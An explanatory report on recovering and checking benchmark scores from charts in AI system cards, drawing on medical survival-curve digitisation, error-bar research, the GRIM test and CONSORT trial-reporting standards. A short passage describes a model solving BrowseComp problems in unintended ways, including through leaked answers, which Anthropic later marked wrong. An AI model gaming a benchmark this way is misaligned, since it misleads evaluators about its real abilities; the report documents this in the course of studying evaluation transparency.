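Medical researchers have used charts to rebuild the records of individual patients. They start from a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the share of patients still alive over time. The curve begins at 100% and drops by a step whenever someone dies. Patients who leave the study, or are still alive when it ends, are called censored, and they stop counting from that moment without causing a step.

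*Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data* (Guyot, Ades and colleagues, 2012) presents an algorithm that reconstructs a list of patients, each with a time of death or censoring, from a digitised survival curve. The algorithm also uses the number of patients still under observation at certain times and the total number of deaths, if the paper containing the curve reports them, because the curve alone doesn't show how many patients died at each drop. A fall from 50% to 45% could mean that one of ten remaining patients died, or ten of a hundred.

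Three people tested the algorithm on six pairs of published curves, and each did the whole exercise twice. With both counts, survival rates from the rebuilt data differed from the published ones by 0.27 percentage points on average, and median survival times differed by about 1%. Leaving out the counts hardly changed these figures. But it did affect the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups over the whole period. The ratio was off by less than 2% on average with both counts. With neither, it was off by about 20% on average and by a factor of more than four in bad cases, and Guyot and colleagues called such ratios "frankly unusable".

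The difference arises because a survival rate is a single height on the curve, while a hazard ratio depends on how many patients remained at every step. In *Life Expectancy in Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a review of a muscle-wasting disease, researchers used the same approach but could not adequately rebuild the curves from 4 of 18 articles because those articles did not report the number of deaths. The other 14 articles reported 1,049 deaths in total, and the digitised curves gave 1,050. For a chart in a system card, the equivalent counts are the numbers of items and runs, and printing them can help an outsider more than a sharper image would.

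Even so, a chart can be read much more precisely if the PDF stores it as a vector image rather than a raster image. A raster image is a grid of pixels, while a vector image is a list of drawing instructions with coordinates. Liu, Rich and Hanley (2014), in *Recovering the raw data behind a non-parametric survival curve*, took the coordinates directly from these instructions instead of clicking on points, so anyone who repeats the extraction gets identical numbers. The coordinates are converted to values in the same way as before. On an axis 1.6 inches tall, a raster image at 300 dots per inch has 480 pixels, so one pixel is worth about 0.2 points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The vector coordinates are precise to about 0.001 points, roughly 200 times better.

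That precision would be enough to recover exact counts from many benchmark charts. The average of five runs on 500 items can only take values 0.04 percentage points apart. If the developer plotted the unrounded average, a reader can tell these values apart in a vector image but not in a raster image.

Vector charts can also contain data that nobody meant to publish. Hanley had asked for the yearly figures behind a chart from a large trial of prostate cancer screening, and an epidemiologist on the study told him that nobody could recover them from the chart. But the chart was surprisingly slow to redraw, and when he looked at the file, he found about 162,000 line segments and dots, one for every man in the trial. Stata, the statistics program that drew the curves, had placed a mark for each man at the time his follow-up ended, even if the mark was invisible. Liu and colleagues found that Stata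 left considerably more of this data in its charts than the other programs they tried.

### When software does the reading

A person can digitise a few scores from one system card in minutes. For hundreds of charts, a program that finds the axes and data points by itself would be better. Such programs now match people on some kinds of chart and do much worse on others.

*SurvdigitizeR* (Zhang, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates the reading of survival curves. The program locates the axes, separates the curves by colour and converts the pixels to data values, but the user must enter the number of curves and the spacing of the axis marks. In the paper's test on 60 charts of simulated data, the program's average error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a trained person digitising the same charts. The program was closer on 37 of the 60.

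The program's advantage over the person depended on how cluttered the chart was. Many survival curves carry small ticks that mark censored patients. Without these ticks, the program's average error was 0.9 points and the person's was 1.5. With them, the program's rose to 1.6 and the person's was 1.3. The effect of several curves on one chart is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that the person did better when there were three, but their results table gives average errors of 1.6 points for the person and 1.4 for the program.

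All these errors are several times larger than the 0.27 points that Guyot and colleagues reported. Much of the difference probably comes from how the errors were measured. Zhang and colleagues compared the curves at 100 evenly spaced times, and some of those times fall next to a step, where a small horizontal misreading produces an error as large as the step. In a group of 25 patients, each step is at least four points. The person's errors were indeed largest on the charts with the fewest patients.

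Bar charts, which are common in system cards, were harder for software to read. Cardaras, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data*, built a program that takes a PDF, picks out the bar charts, reads the text on them and measures the bars. They tried it on 28 bar charts from ten trials of treatments for an eye disease. The program recognised 26 of the charts and found 292 of the 369 bars on them (79.1%). Of the bars it found, it measured 81.2% to within 5% of the correct value, 63.0% to within 2% and 48.6% to within 1%.

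Those percentages leave out the missing bars. Of all 369 bars, about 64% had a value within 5% of the "correct" figure and 38% had one within 1%. The correct figures were the average of two people's readings in WebPlotDigitizer, so a small part of the disagreement may be human error.

Most of the worst errors came from misread text, especially confusion between the digits 2 and 7. If the program misreads the 20 on an axis as 70, it can get the values wrong even when it measures every bar perfectly. Dense gridlines hid some bars. The program also assumes a linear axis, so it would fail on a logarithmic one. A person would rarely make any of these mistakes, and would usually notice if a bar had no value in the table.

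These results are a poor guide to how well the general AI models of late 2026 can read charts. Cardaras and colleagues relied mostly on hand-written rules, and only the part of their program that sorts figures by type had learned from examples. They describe newer systems that learn more of the task, such as DePlot, which turns a plot into a table so that a language model can reason about it. They also mention ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. A good score on such questions would not show that a model can digitise charts accurately, because someone can see which of two bars is taller without knowing either value.

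An outsider who wants to use an AI model to read values from a chart can test it as Cramond and colleagues tested people, by plotting invented scores in the same style as the system card's chart, asking the model for the values and comparing its answers with the originals. The test should include the awkward features of the real chart, such as its gridlines, colours and type of axis, because these caused the earlier programs to fail.

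### Where readings go wrong

A careful person can read values from a chart to within about a pixel if every value has a marker, the ticks line up with the markers, and no markers overlap. Turner and colleagues traced their largest discrepancies to lines without markers, misaligned ticks and mistakes in the original graphs. Overlapping markers would probably have caused large discrepancies too, but they excluded the five graphs on which the points were impossible to separate.

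Markers are particularly likely to overlap in system cards because the best models often score close together. On the 400-pixel axis, a round marker eight pixels wide covers two percentage points. Two markers in the same column therefore overlap if the models' scores are less than two points apart, and at 0.2 points apart one hides the other almost completely. Mikolajewicz and Komarova's finding that marker size makes no difference applies to markers whose centres the reader can see.

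Some of these failures are easy to catch. *Exploring the optimal regimen in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma*, a plan for a review of liver cancer trials, has reviewers compare the median survival time from each rebuilt curve with the one printed in the article, and repeat the extraction if the two differ by more than 0.2 months. They will also digitise the same curves with a second program. A reader of a system card can do something similar whenever the text states one of the scores in the chart. If the value read from that bar matches the stated score, the reader has probably marked the axis correctly.

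A second reader also helps. Turner and colleagues think one reader is enough for most graphs but suggest several for lines without markers. Two readers who agree can still both be wrong if they relied on the same misaligned tick.

People also make errors when they copy numbers from text and tables. Cramond and colleagues describe transcription errors as a common problem in medical reviews, and some are found only after the review is published. They give no error rate, so we can't tell from their paper whether people make more mistakes with tables or with charts. Nearly every digitised value is slightly wrong, whereas a copied value is usually exact but occasionally very wrong, as when someone types 84 for 48. Digitisation can also produce large errors if the reader picks the wrong line or the wrong type of axis. For a single score, a printed number is clearly better because the reader can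 check it at a glance.

Neither method can correct an error in the chart itself. *Accumulation-depuration data collection in support of toxicokinetic modelling*, which describes a database on how organisms take up and shed chemicals, reports removing some datasets because the raw data did not match the published plot. Anyone who digitised the mislabelled figures in Anthropic's Fable 5 card before the company corrected them could have read the scores accurately but assigned them to the wrong model.

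## What a chart leaves out even when it is read perfectly

Suppose an outsider recovers every value on a chart exactly, as a vector image sometimes allows. The outsider then has a list of models and scores, possibly with the length of each error bar. Anyone could redraw the chart from this list, but checking the scores would take more information. A typical bar chart omits:

- how many items and runs lie behind each score
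- what the error bars represent
- which items each model got right
- which attempts failed, and whether the developer excluded them
- any results that the developer chose not to plot

Developers can supply all of this in a caption, the surrounding text or a data file, and some supply part of it.

### One bar, many possible results

A bar at 80% has the same height whether the model answered 40 of 50 questions correctly or 400 of 500, although the standard error is about three times as large with 50 questions.

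A chart in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one dot per model, placed according to a single number that combines the model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic calculates this number using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The card's text gives Mythos 5.1 a value of 161.98 with "n=46" and the older Mythos 5 a value of 159.46 with "n=97". If n is the number of benchmarks, as seems likely, the newer model's dot is based on fewer than half as many results, which readers can't tell from the dot's position.

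The same card describes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In the text, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly below Claude Opus 5 but gives neither score, so readers have to use the chart to see how far each model is from 85%. According to the caption, the problem set is slightly larger than the one in Anthropic's August risk report, but the caption doesn't give its size.

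A chart of scores doesn't show which items a model solved, even to a reader who knows how many there were. Suppose an old model scores 80% on 500 items and a new one scores 84%, a gain of 20 items. The new model may have solved everything the old one did plus 20 more, or it may have solved 60 new items and failed 40 that the old one got right. A customer would care which happened, because in the second case 40 tasks that used to work no longer do. The second case is also much weaker evidence of real progress, as a paired comparison of the two models' answers would show.

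The name under a bar can also mislead, because Claude Opus 4.8 served as a fallback for Claude Fable 5 and answered some of the requests sent to it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. If that figure means that every task triggered the fallback, a ProgramBench bar labelled "Fable 5" would partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8.

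### Error bars without a label

*Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) describes how error bars can show the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread, as well as the standard errors and 95% intervals mentioned earlier.

If a model scores 80% on a single run of 500 items, an error bar of one standard error extends 1.8 points each way, and a 95% interval extends 3.5. A developer could also repeat the test and plot the standard deviation of the run scores. In the earlier example, where the model had a 50% chance of answering each of 200 of the 500 items correctly, that bar would extend about 1.4 points each way.

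Readers often judge two scores by whether their error bars overlap, which can make a difference look more or less certain than it is. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on separate sets of 500 items. Bars of one standard error don't overlap, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. If the scores are 80% and 86%, the 95% intervals overlap slightly, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time.

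Many scientists misread error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals adjusted a figure until two averages looked just far enough apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance, and did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. Many also overlooked whether the two averages were independent. This matters for most benchmark charts, because the models usually answer the same items, so their averages are not independent.

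*Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a survey in which 31.5% of published authors misread error bars when judging significance. It also warns that many error bars in the literature may have no label.

When a chart doesn't say what its error bars show, a reader might guess from the customs of the field. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, a survey of scientific papers, found that 77.6% of papers with bar graphs used standard errors and 15.3% used standard deviations. Customs are less settled among AI evaluators. Anthropic plots its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with 95% intervals, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for the original, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which adds human test-takers, uses 80% intervals. For the same uncertainty, an 80% bar is about two-thirds as long as a 95% bar.

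A label can also leave out how the developer calculated the interval, which readers need to know to judge whether its length is right. Anthropic does explain this for its index. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that covered 95% of the results. For a simple average, scores from random 80% subsets vary only half as much as scores from entirely new sets of the original size. If the index behaves similarly and Anthropic did not correct for this, its error bars are about half as long as they should be.

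Standard errors from only a few runs need particular care. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the range within one standard error of the average is a 68% confidence interval for a large sample but only a 58% interval for three measurements.

### Checking a printed score with arithmetic

Readers can test some printed scores without further data. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for averages of whole numbers and applied it to psychology papers. The same check works for benchmarks that mark every answer right or wrong, and it turns the arithmetic used earlier on Astra's virology score into a repeatable procedure.

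Suppose a system card reports 87.3% on a benchmark of 198 items. The check has four steps:

1. Multiply the score by the number of items: 0.873 × 198 = 172.854.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 173.
3. Divide by the number of items and round as the developer did: 173/198 = 87.4%.
4. Compare this with the reported score.

On a 198-question test, 172 correct answers give 86.9% and 173 give 87.4%, so a single complete run can't score 87.3%. Two, three or four complete runs can't average 87.3% either, but five can, with 864 correct answers out of 990. The developer may instead have dropped a question, since 172 out of 197 is also 87.3%, or truncated 87.37% to 87.3% instead of rounding it to 87.4%. The reader can't tell from the score which explanation is right, but can ask the developer.

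The check becomes less useful as the number of answers grows. Of the 1,000 percentages from 0.0% to 99.9%, one run of 198 items can produce only 198, so a random typing error would have about an 80% chance of creating an impossible score. Five runs can produce 990 of the 1,000, so the check would miss almost any error.

Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. An impossible benchmark score is weaker evidence of a mistake, because developers often average several runs. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test requires whole-number observations and a known sample size, so a benchmark with partial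 credit may not qualify. *GRIM*, a guide to the R package scrutiny, explains how to automate the check for scores that do qualify.

A value read off a chart is usually too imprecise to show whether a score comes from more than one run. On 198 items, possible single-run scores are about 0.5 points apart. If someone reads 87.3% from a chart and could be wrong by half a point, the true score might be 86.9% or 87.4%, and a single run could produce either. To rule out both, the reading would have to be accurate to about 0.07 points, which is less than a third of a pixel on the 400-pixel axis used earlier.

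Scores reported to two decimal places can help readers estimate how many items a benchmark has. According to the change log in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more problems on BrowseComp, a test of web research, that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If three items are worth 0.24 points, the benchmark has about 1,250 items, or between 1,200 and 1,304 after allowing for rounding.

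A second correction supports this estimate. Anthropic flagged 11 solutions in a multi-agent version of the test and reran those problems with the leaked answers removed. Eight were still correct. Losing the other three, the same number as in the first correction, again lowered the score by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. On a 400-pixel chart, each correction would have moved the value by about one pixel.

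According to the log, Anthropic also gave the group of agents another try at its flagged problems but did not give the single agent one. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so scores for the others may still include solutions of this kind.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 with a livestream that included faulty bar charts. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) described one chart with bars of equal height for 69.1% and 30.8%, and a taller bar for 52.8%. In another chart, about deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup". Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, but the originals remained in the livestream.

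Viewers could spot the mistakes because the charts had printed numbers. Without those numbers, someone could have measured the first chart perfectly and recorded equal scores for two models that were 38 points apart.

However, the printed number was not always correct. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that OpenAI later changed GPT-5's deception rate from 50% to 16.5%, so the short bar was probably closer to the correct rate than its label. Readers noticed the problem because the bar and the label did not match.

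If a developer plots the wrong data, a chart's bars and labels can match and both be wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 because the chart showed scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, instead of the semi-private set. To catch that error, a reader would have needed the correct scores from another source, such as the benchmark's organisers.

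### Results that never reach a chart

A developer could also publish a chart with no values on its vertical axis. Readers would see which model did better and, if they knew the axis was linear and started at zero, could work out the ratio between two scores, but they could not recover the scores themselves. Anthropic went further with some measurements of its own research and published its conclusion but not the values behind it.

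One of Anthropic's risk thresholds concerns whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the company says its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It had redacted many of those measures from the public version of its August risk report as too sensitive. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its card for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders could not tell from these statements whether the estimated speed-up was 1.1 times or 1.9 times.

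In his review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz notes that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times in November, and possibly as much as 3. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the new model did not cross the threshold. METR's estimate came later and may rest on a different definition of speed-up, so it doesn't prove that the September conclusion was wrong. But with an estimate this close to two, readers need the underlying values to judge the decision.

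Developers also leave out ordinary test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test without giving the result, and that Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 did the same several times.

For METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic shared scores for that model and others on 212 benchmarks. The capability chapter of the public card covers about 35 benchmarks, and other chapters add more. Selective reporting can make chance look like progress. If a new model were exactly as good as the old one, it would still score higher on about half of the 212 benchmarks by chance, enough to fill that chapter three times. Anthropic's card includes unfavourable results, such as a CoBench score below Opus 5's, which is some evidence against such selection. Readers would need at least a list of all the tests to know how representative the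 published ones are.

### What charts show better than tables

Charts are still the best way to show some results, especially trade-offs. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares models by their scores and their cost per task. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no rival beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. In November 2026, OpenAI's models occupied most of this frontier, and Anthropic's and Meta's occupied the rest. A reader can see this at once on a chart, but would have to compare many pairs of models to find it in a table.

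A curve can also show where the gap between two models changes. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes two hacking tests where Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 on a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. A table with only the six-hour scores would not show how close the models were at two hours.

Fidler and Loftus argue that scientists should use figures with error bars instead of p values, the usual measure of statistical significance (*Why Figures with Error Bars Should Replace p Values*, 2009). Many researchers misread error bars, so this would work only if the figures included a clear explanation of the bars.

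Some charts show more than an average. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic plots all eight attempts by each model at predicting whether altered virus shells will package properly, so readers can see the number of attempts and how much the results varied. Only 13.4% of the articles surveyed in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* included a plot of individual values.

Charts are also good for showing trends over time. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That change in slope is much easier to see on a chart than in a column of scores. Epoch AI also publishes a table of each model's release date, score and 90% interval, so anyone can check the slope without estimating values from the chart.

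## What clinical trial reports must contain under CONSORT

Medical researchers have worked on a similar reporting problem for more than thirty years. In a randomised trial, they assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison group and see which group does better. Most doctors know the trial only from its published report. If the report leaves out how many patients quit, or when the researchers chose their measure of success, a doctor can't tell how far to trust the result and usually can't repeat the trial.

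CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of the minimum that a clinical trial report should contain. Most of its items have a close equivalent in AI testing. Researchers have also measured how well authors follow CONSORT, which gives some idea of what a checklist for system cards could achieve.

### Four versions since 1996

Two groups of researchers proposed standards for trial reports in 1994, and their work led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Douglas Altman, a statistician who helped lead the project, wrote that year that "readers should not have to infer what was probably done". The CONSORT group revised the checklist in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey of 317 people, mostly specialists in research methods, and the two-day meeting of 30 experts that informed the latest version.

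The 2025 checklist has 30 items. Its additions include data sharing, missing data and the treatment that patients actually received. Authors have had little time to adopt them, so nearly all the evidence about CONSORT's effect comes from earlier versions.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a long companion guide by the same authors, gives the reasons for each item and cites studies of how often reports omit it. The guide stresses that the checklist does not measure a trial's quality. A team could report all 30 items faithfully and still have run a bad trial, but readers could then see what was wrong with it.

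### Choosing the measure before seeing the result

Item 2 requires the report to give the trial's public registry, registration number and registration date. Researchers register the trial before the first patient joins, which makes it harder to hide a whole trial that went badly. Registration became much more common after September 2004, when a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would consider only trials registered in advance.

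A registry entry is short and often leaves important points ambiguous. Item 3 therefore requires authors to state where readers can find the protocol (the full trial plan) and the statistical analysis plan. Hopewell and colleagues want the trial's steering committee to approve the protocol before anyone assigns a patient to a group, and the analysis plan before the dataset closes. Later versions should record each change with its date and reason.

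The plan has to define the trial's outcomes precisely, and item 14 lists the parts of that definition. In a trial that measures depression, for example, the researchers must name the questionnaire and say whether they use the total score. They must also choose between each patient's final score and the change since the start, and decide how to combine the patients' results. They could report the average change or the share of patients whose score fell by at least half. They must also set the date of the measurement they will use.

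Each of these choices can change the result even if the patients' answers stay the same. Similarly, the rule for combining several attempts can change a benchmark score even if the model's answers stay the same.

Trial reports have often failed to meet CONSORT's requirement to define the primary outcome, which is the outcome that matters most and determines how many patients the trial needs. Only about half of the trials published in 2000 and 2006 named one. Reporting has improved since, but in recent samples from particular fields, two-thirds of trials still did not define it completely.

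Researchers may change the plan after the trial starts, but item 10 requires them to report and explain the change. Hopewell and colleagues give the example of a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer patients died than expected, so the trial would have been too small to detect a difference. The steering committee added a second primary outcome that also counted hospital admissions for heart problems. The monitoring board had noticed the low death rate in a masked analysis, which makes it less likely that anyone picked the new outcome because it favoured the treatment.

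Many changes to trial outcomes go unexplained. One study compared the protocols of 102 trials with their published reports and found that 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. A second study found such differences in 40% of 48 Canadian trials. None of the 150 reports across the two studies mentioned the changes.

### What the patients received and what became of them

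Under item 13, authors must describe the treatment in enough detail for a doctor to give it the same way. For a drug, this includes the dose, the timing and the rules for adjusting it. *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications* cites studies in which 40% to 89% of trial reports did not describe the treatment adequately.

Trial reports should describe the comparison group's treatment as carefully as the new treatment, but they seldom do. In a review of 214 trials in children, the reports scored an average of 8.45 on a checklist for describing the new treatment and 5.81 for standard care. In a system card, the comparison group is the older models and competitors' models in the same table. A developer that spends weeks tuning the scaffold for its own model but runs a rival's model on default settings should disclose this.

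Item 24, new in 2025, covers the treatment as patients received it. In a trial of heart drugs, 79.3% of one group and 95.2% of the other followed the planned treatment. A reader who knew only the plan would assume that both groups had followed it. Few trials report this well. Of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, only 14% described the operation as surgeons had carried it out.

The item also covers any other care that patients received during the trial. A review of 164 heart trials found that 71% reported this care inadequately, and those trials tended to show larger benefits. That is a reason to be wary when a report omits it, though it doesn't prove that the extra care caused the benefits. AI tests can also depart from their plan. When Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5, the test measured a mixture of the two models instead of Fable 5 alone.

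Under item 21, authors state which patients they included in each analysis and how they handled missing results, because some patients move away, feel too ill to continue or stop coming. The usual recommendation is to count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. If a drug makes the sickest patients drop out and the researchers analyse only those who stayed, the drug will look better than it is.

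Counting every participant requires an assumption about those whose results are missing. In one trial of treatments to stop smoking, the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had started smoking again. They then repeated the analysis without the dropouts, and again with statistical estimates of their results. If all three analyses agree, the assumption hardly matters. In the laboratory test where OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals first as wrong answers and then as right ones, the assumption changed the result a great deal.

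Under item 22, authors report, usually in a diagram, how many patients the researchers assigned to each group and how many received the treatment, dropped out and entered the final analysis. They also give the reasons for each loss, and separate patients who left from patients whom the researchers removed. Removals deserve more suspicion because the researchers chose to make them.

A count like this would make many benchmark scores easier to interpret. Suppose a developer starts with 500 items and removes 12 because their answer keys are wrong. Of the other 488, the model runs out of time on 10 and refuses 8. It finishes 470 and gets 376 right. The score is 80.0% of the finished items, 77.0% of the valid ones and 75.2% of the original set. All three figures are defensible, and a reader with the full count can calculate each one.

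Under item 26, authors report the number of patients analysed for each outcome, the result in each group, and the size of the difference with its precision. In a trial of early and delayed treatment for newborns, 429 of 1,344 babies in the early group (31.9%) died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of birth, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) in the delayed group. The report gave both the absolute difference, 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9), and the relative risk, 0.84. Hopewell and colleagues ask for both because doctors and patients tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure.

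The CONSORT guidance also warns against the common mistake of giving a confidence interval for each group but none for the difference between them. A system card has the same defect if it claims that one model beats another but gives error bars only for each model's score.

### The record of each patient

Item 4 is the closest CONSORT comes to requiring item-level results. Authors should state where and how others can get each participant's anonymised record, a data dictionary that explains every variable, and the statistical code. Hopewell and colleagues want data to be shared as openly as possible, with restrictions only where necessary. Patients must have consented to sharing, and full anonymisation can be difficult. If authors can't share some of the data, they should explain why.

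Patient records can contain information that published averages omit. When researchers reanalysed the patient records from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, they found evidence of important harms that the published reports had left out. Other researchers have used raw data to detect trials that appear fraudulent.

Getting a statement about data is much easier than getting the data. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes a sample of 157 research articles, 50 of which indicated that their data were available in some way. The researchers emailed 38 of the authors. Sixteen replied, and six (16% of those asked) sent data. For an earlier, smaller study, *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, Savage and Vickers (2009) wrote to ten authors whose journals explicitly required them to share data. Four refused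 and did not change their minds when reminded of the journals' rule. Three never answered, two had dead email addresses, and one asked for more details.

Data that authors have already deposited are far easier to obtain. In *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research*, a review of studies of blood chemistry and similar measurements, 114 articles pointed to data in a repository or a supplement, and the reviewers found 96 of the datasets (84%). Broken links and wrong files accounted for some of the rest. Finding a dataset does not prove that it reproduces the results. The fields and years also differ from those of the BMJ study, but the gap between 16% and 84% is too wide for those differences alone to explain.

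Journals that require only a data availability statement seem to get mostly promises to share data. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* examined 998 dental papers. In journals that required a statement, 79.7% of papers said the data were available "on reasonable request" and 6.2% linked to a repository. In journals without the rule, 87.1% of papers had no statement.

Researchers who withhold data often have good reasons, but most never give any. *Expanding the data Ark* describes requests for the data from highly cited social science papers and classes 117 datasets as unavailable. For 93 of these, the researchers never replied, despite several reminders. They refused outright for only 21, usually because of legal or ethical limits or because someone else owned the data. An AI developer that offers its test results to "qualified researchers on request" might be more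 responsive, but readers have no reason to assume so until someone asks.

### Did reports improve?

The most quoted evidence is *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, a review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) gathered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding, and a total score. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the 27.

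The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Only five of the 25 differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict threshold, and the typical measure rested on about six evaluations. The largest of the five was in allocation concealment, which means preventing staff from knowing a patient's group before the patient joins. Reports in endorsing journals explained it adequately 81% more often. They were also better at explaining how the researchers produced the random sequence and chose the number of patients.

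There was no difference in the description of the treatment. This is discouraging for AI testing, where the equivalent item is the model with its scaffold and settings. Perhaps one line on a checklist can remind authors to add a sentence about random numbers, while fully describing a treatment takes much more work.

Nobody had randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, so the reviewers could not show that endorsement caused the improvements. Journals that endorse a checklist may already have stricter editors, and reporting was improving everywhere over time. But endorsement often meant only that a journal recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and a stricter policy might have achieved more. Three of the five reviewers disclosed that they had led CONSORT's development.

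Trial reporting has clearly improved over the long term. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used a small OpenAI model to check 21,041 trial reports against the 2010 CONSORT checklist. Reports from before 1990 contained 27.3% of the items, and those from 2010 to 2024 contained 57.0%. Some important items were rare across the whole period, and only 16.1% of reports described allocation concealment and 2.2% explained how to find the protocol. The 2.2% is probably a slight underestimate, because the model read only the main article and some journals put protocols elsewhere.

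A CONSORT compliance score can depend heavily on which language model assigns it. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, September 2026) compared three models' scores for the same 20 trials. Average compliance was 80.8% according to ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% according to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores differed most on items that require judgement, such as whether a report had properly explained why a trial stopped. The 57.0% that Srinivasan and colleagues found might therefore have been much higher or lower with another model. The rise over time is more reliable, since one model scored all the reports. Human reviewers also checked its decisions on 70 articles and judged only about 8% of those decisions wrong.

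Smaller studies done by hand are consistent with this pattern. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, a survey of trials of a dietary fibre, found that reports from 2010 onwards were significantly better than earlier ones on 15 of 36 items and about the same on the rest.

Two randomised experiments tested whether a CONSORT tool makes reports more complete, and their results differed. *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) reports the first, called COBWEB. Forty-one graduate students each received a real trial protocol and had four hours to write up the methods in six parts. For three parts chosen at random, the screen showed the relevant CONSORT item, a list of the details to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, it showed an empty box. Assessors who did not know which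 parts the students had help with scored them out of 10 for completeness. The average was 7.1 with help and 5.0 without.

The sections students wrote with the tool were even more complete than the published articles about the same trials, which averaged 5.4, although most of the students had never written about a trial before. This result somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because the assessors looked for the kind of details that its reminders listed. The tool made no clear difference to the descriptions of blinding and outcomes, which the students had written fairly well without it.

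In the second experiment, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. Editors sent authors who were revising a paper to a website, which gave half of them a checklist tailored to their type of trial and the other half only a tool for drawing the patient flow diagram. Revised papers in the first group contained 51% of the most important items, compared with 47% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

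The tailored checklist could still have helped by up to about ten percentage points, given the experiment's margin of error. The researchers excluded 127 of the 324 papers, mostly because the journals had wrongly identified them as randomised trials. Nearly a quarter of the authors who did have a randomised trial chose the wrong type from the menu. The researchers also couldn't establish how many authors had completed the checklist.

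Timing may explain the different results. The students saw the reminders while they wrote, but authors at the 46 journals got theirs when the paper was nearly finished, and by then a missing detail may be hard to recover. If the same holds for system cards, a developer should build the list into its testing software, so that the software saves each setting as the tests run. This would probably achieve more than checking the finished card the week before a launch.

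### Registries and switched outcomes

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) monitored trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and compared the outcomes in each report with those the researchers had specified in advance. They found 58 misreported trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each.

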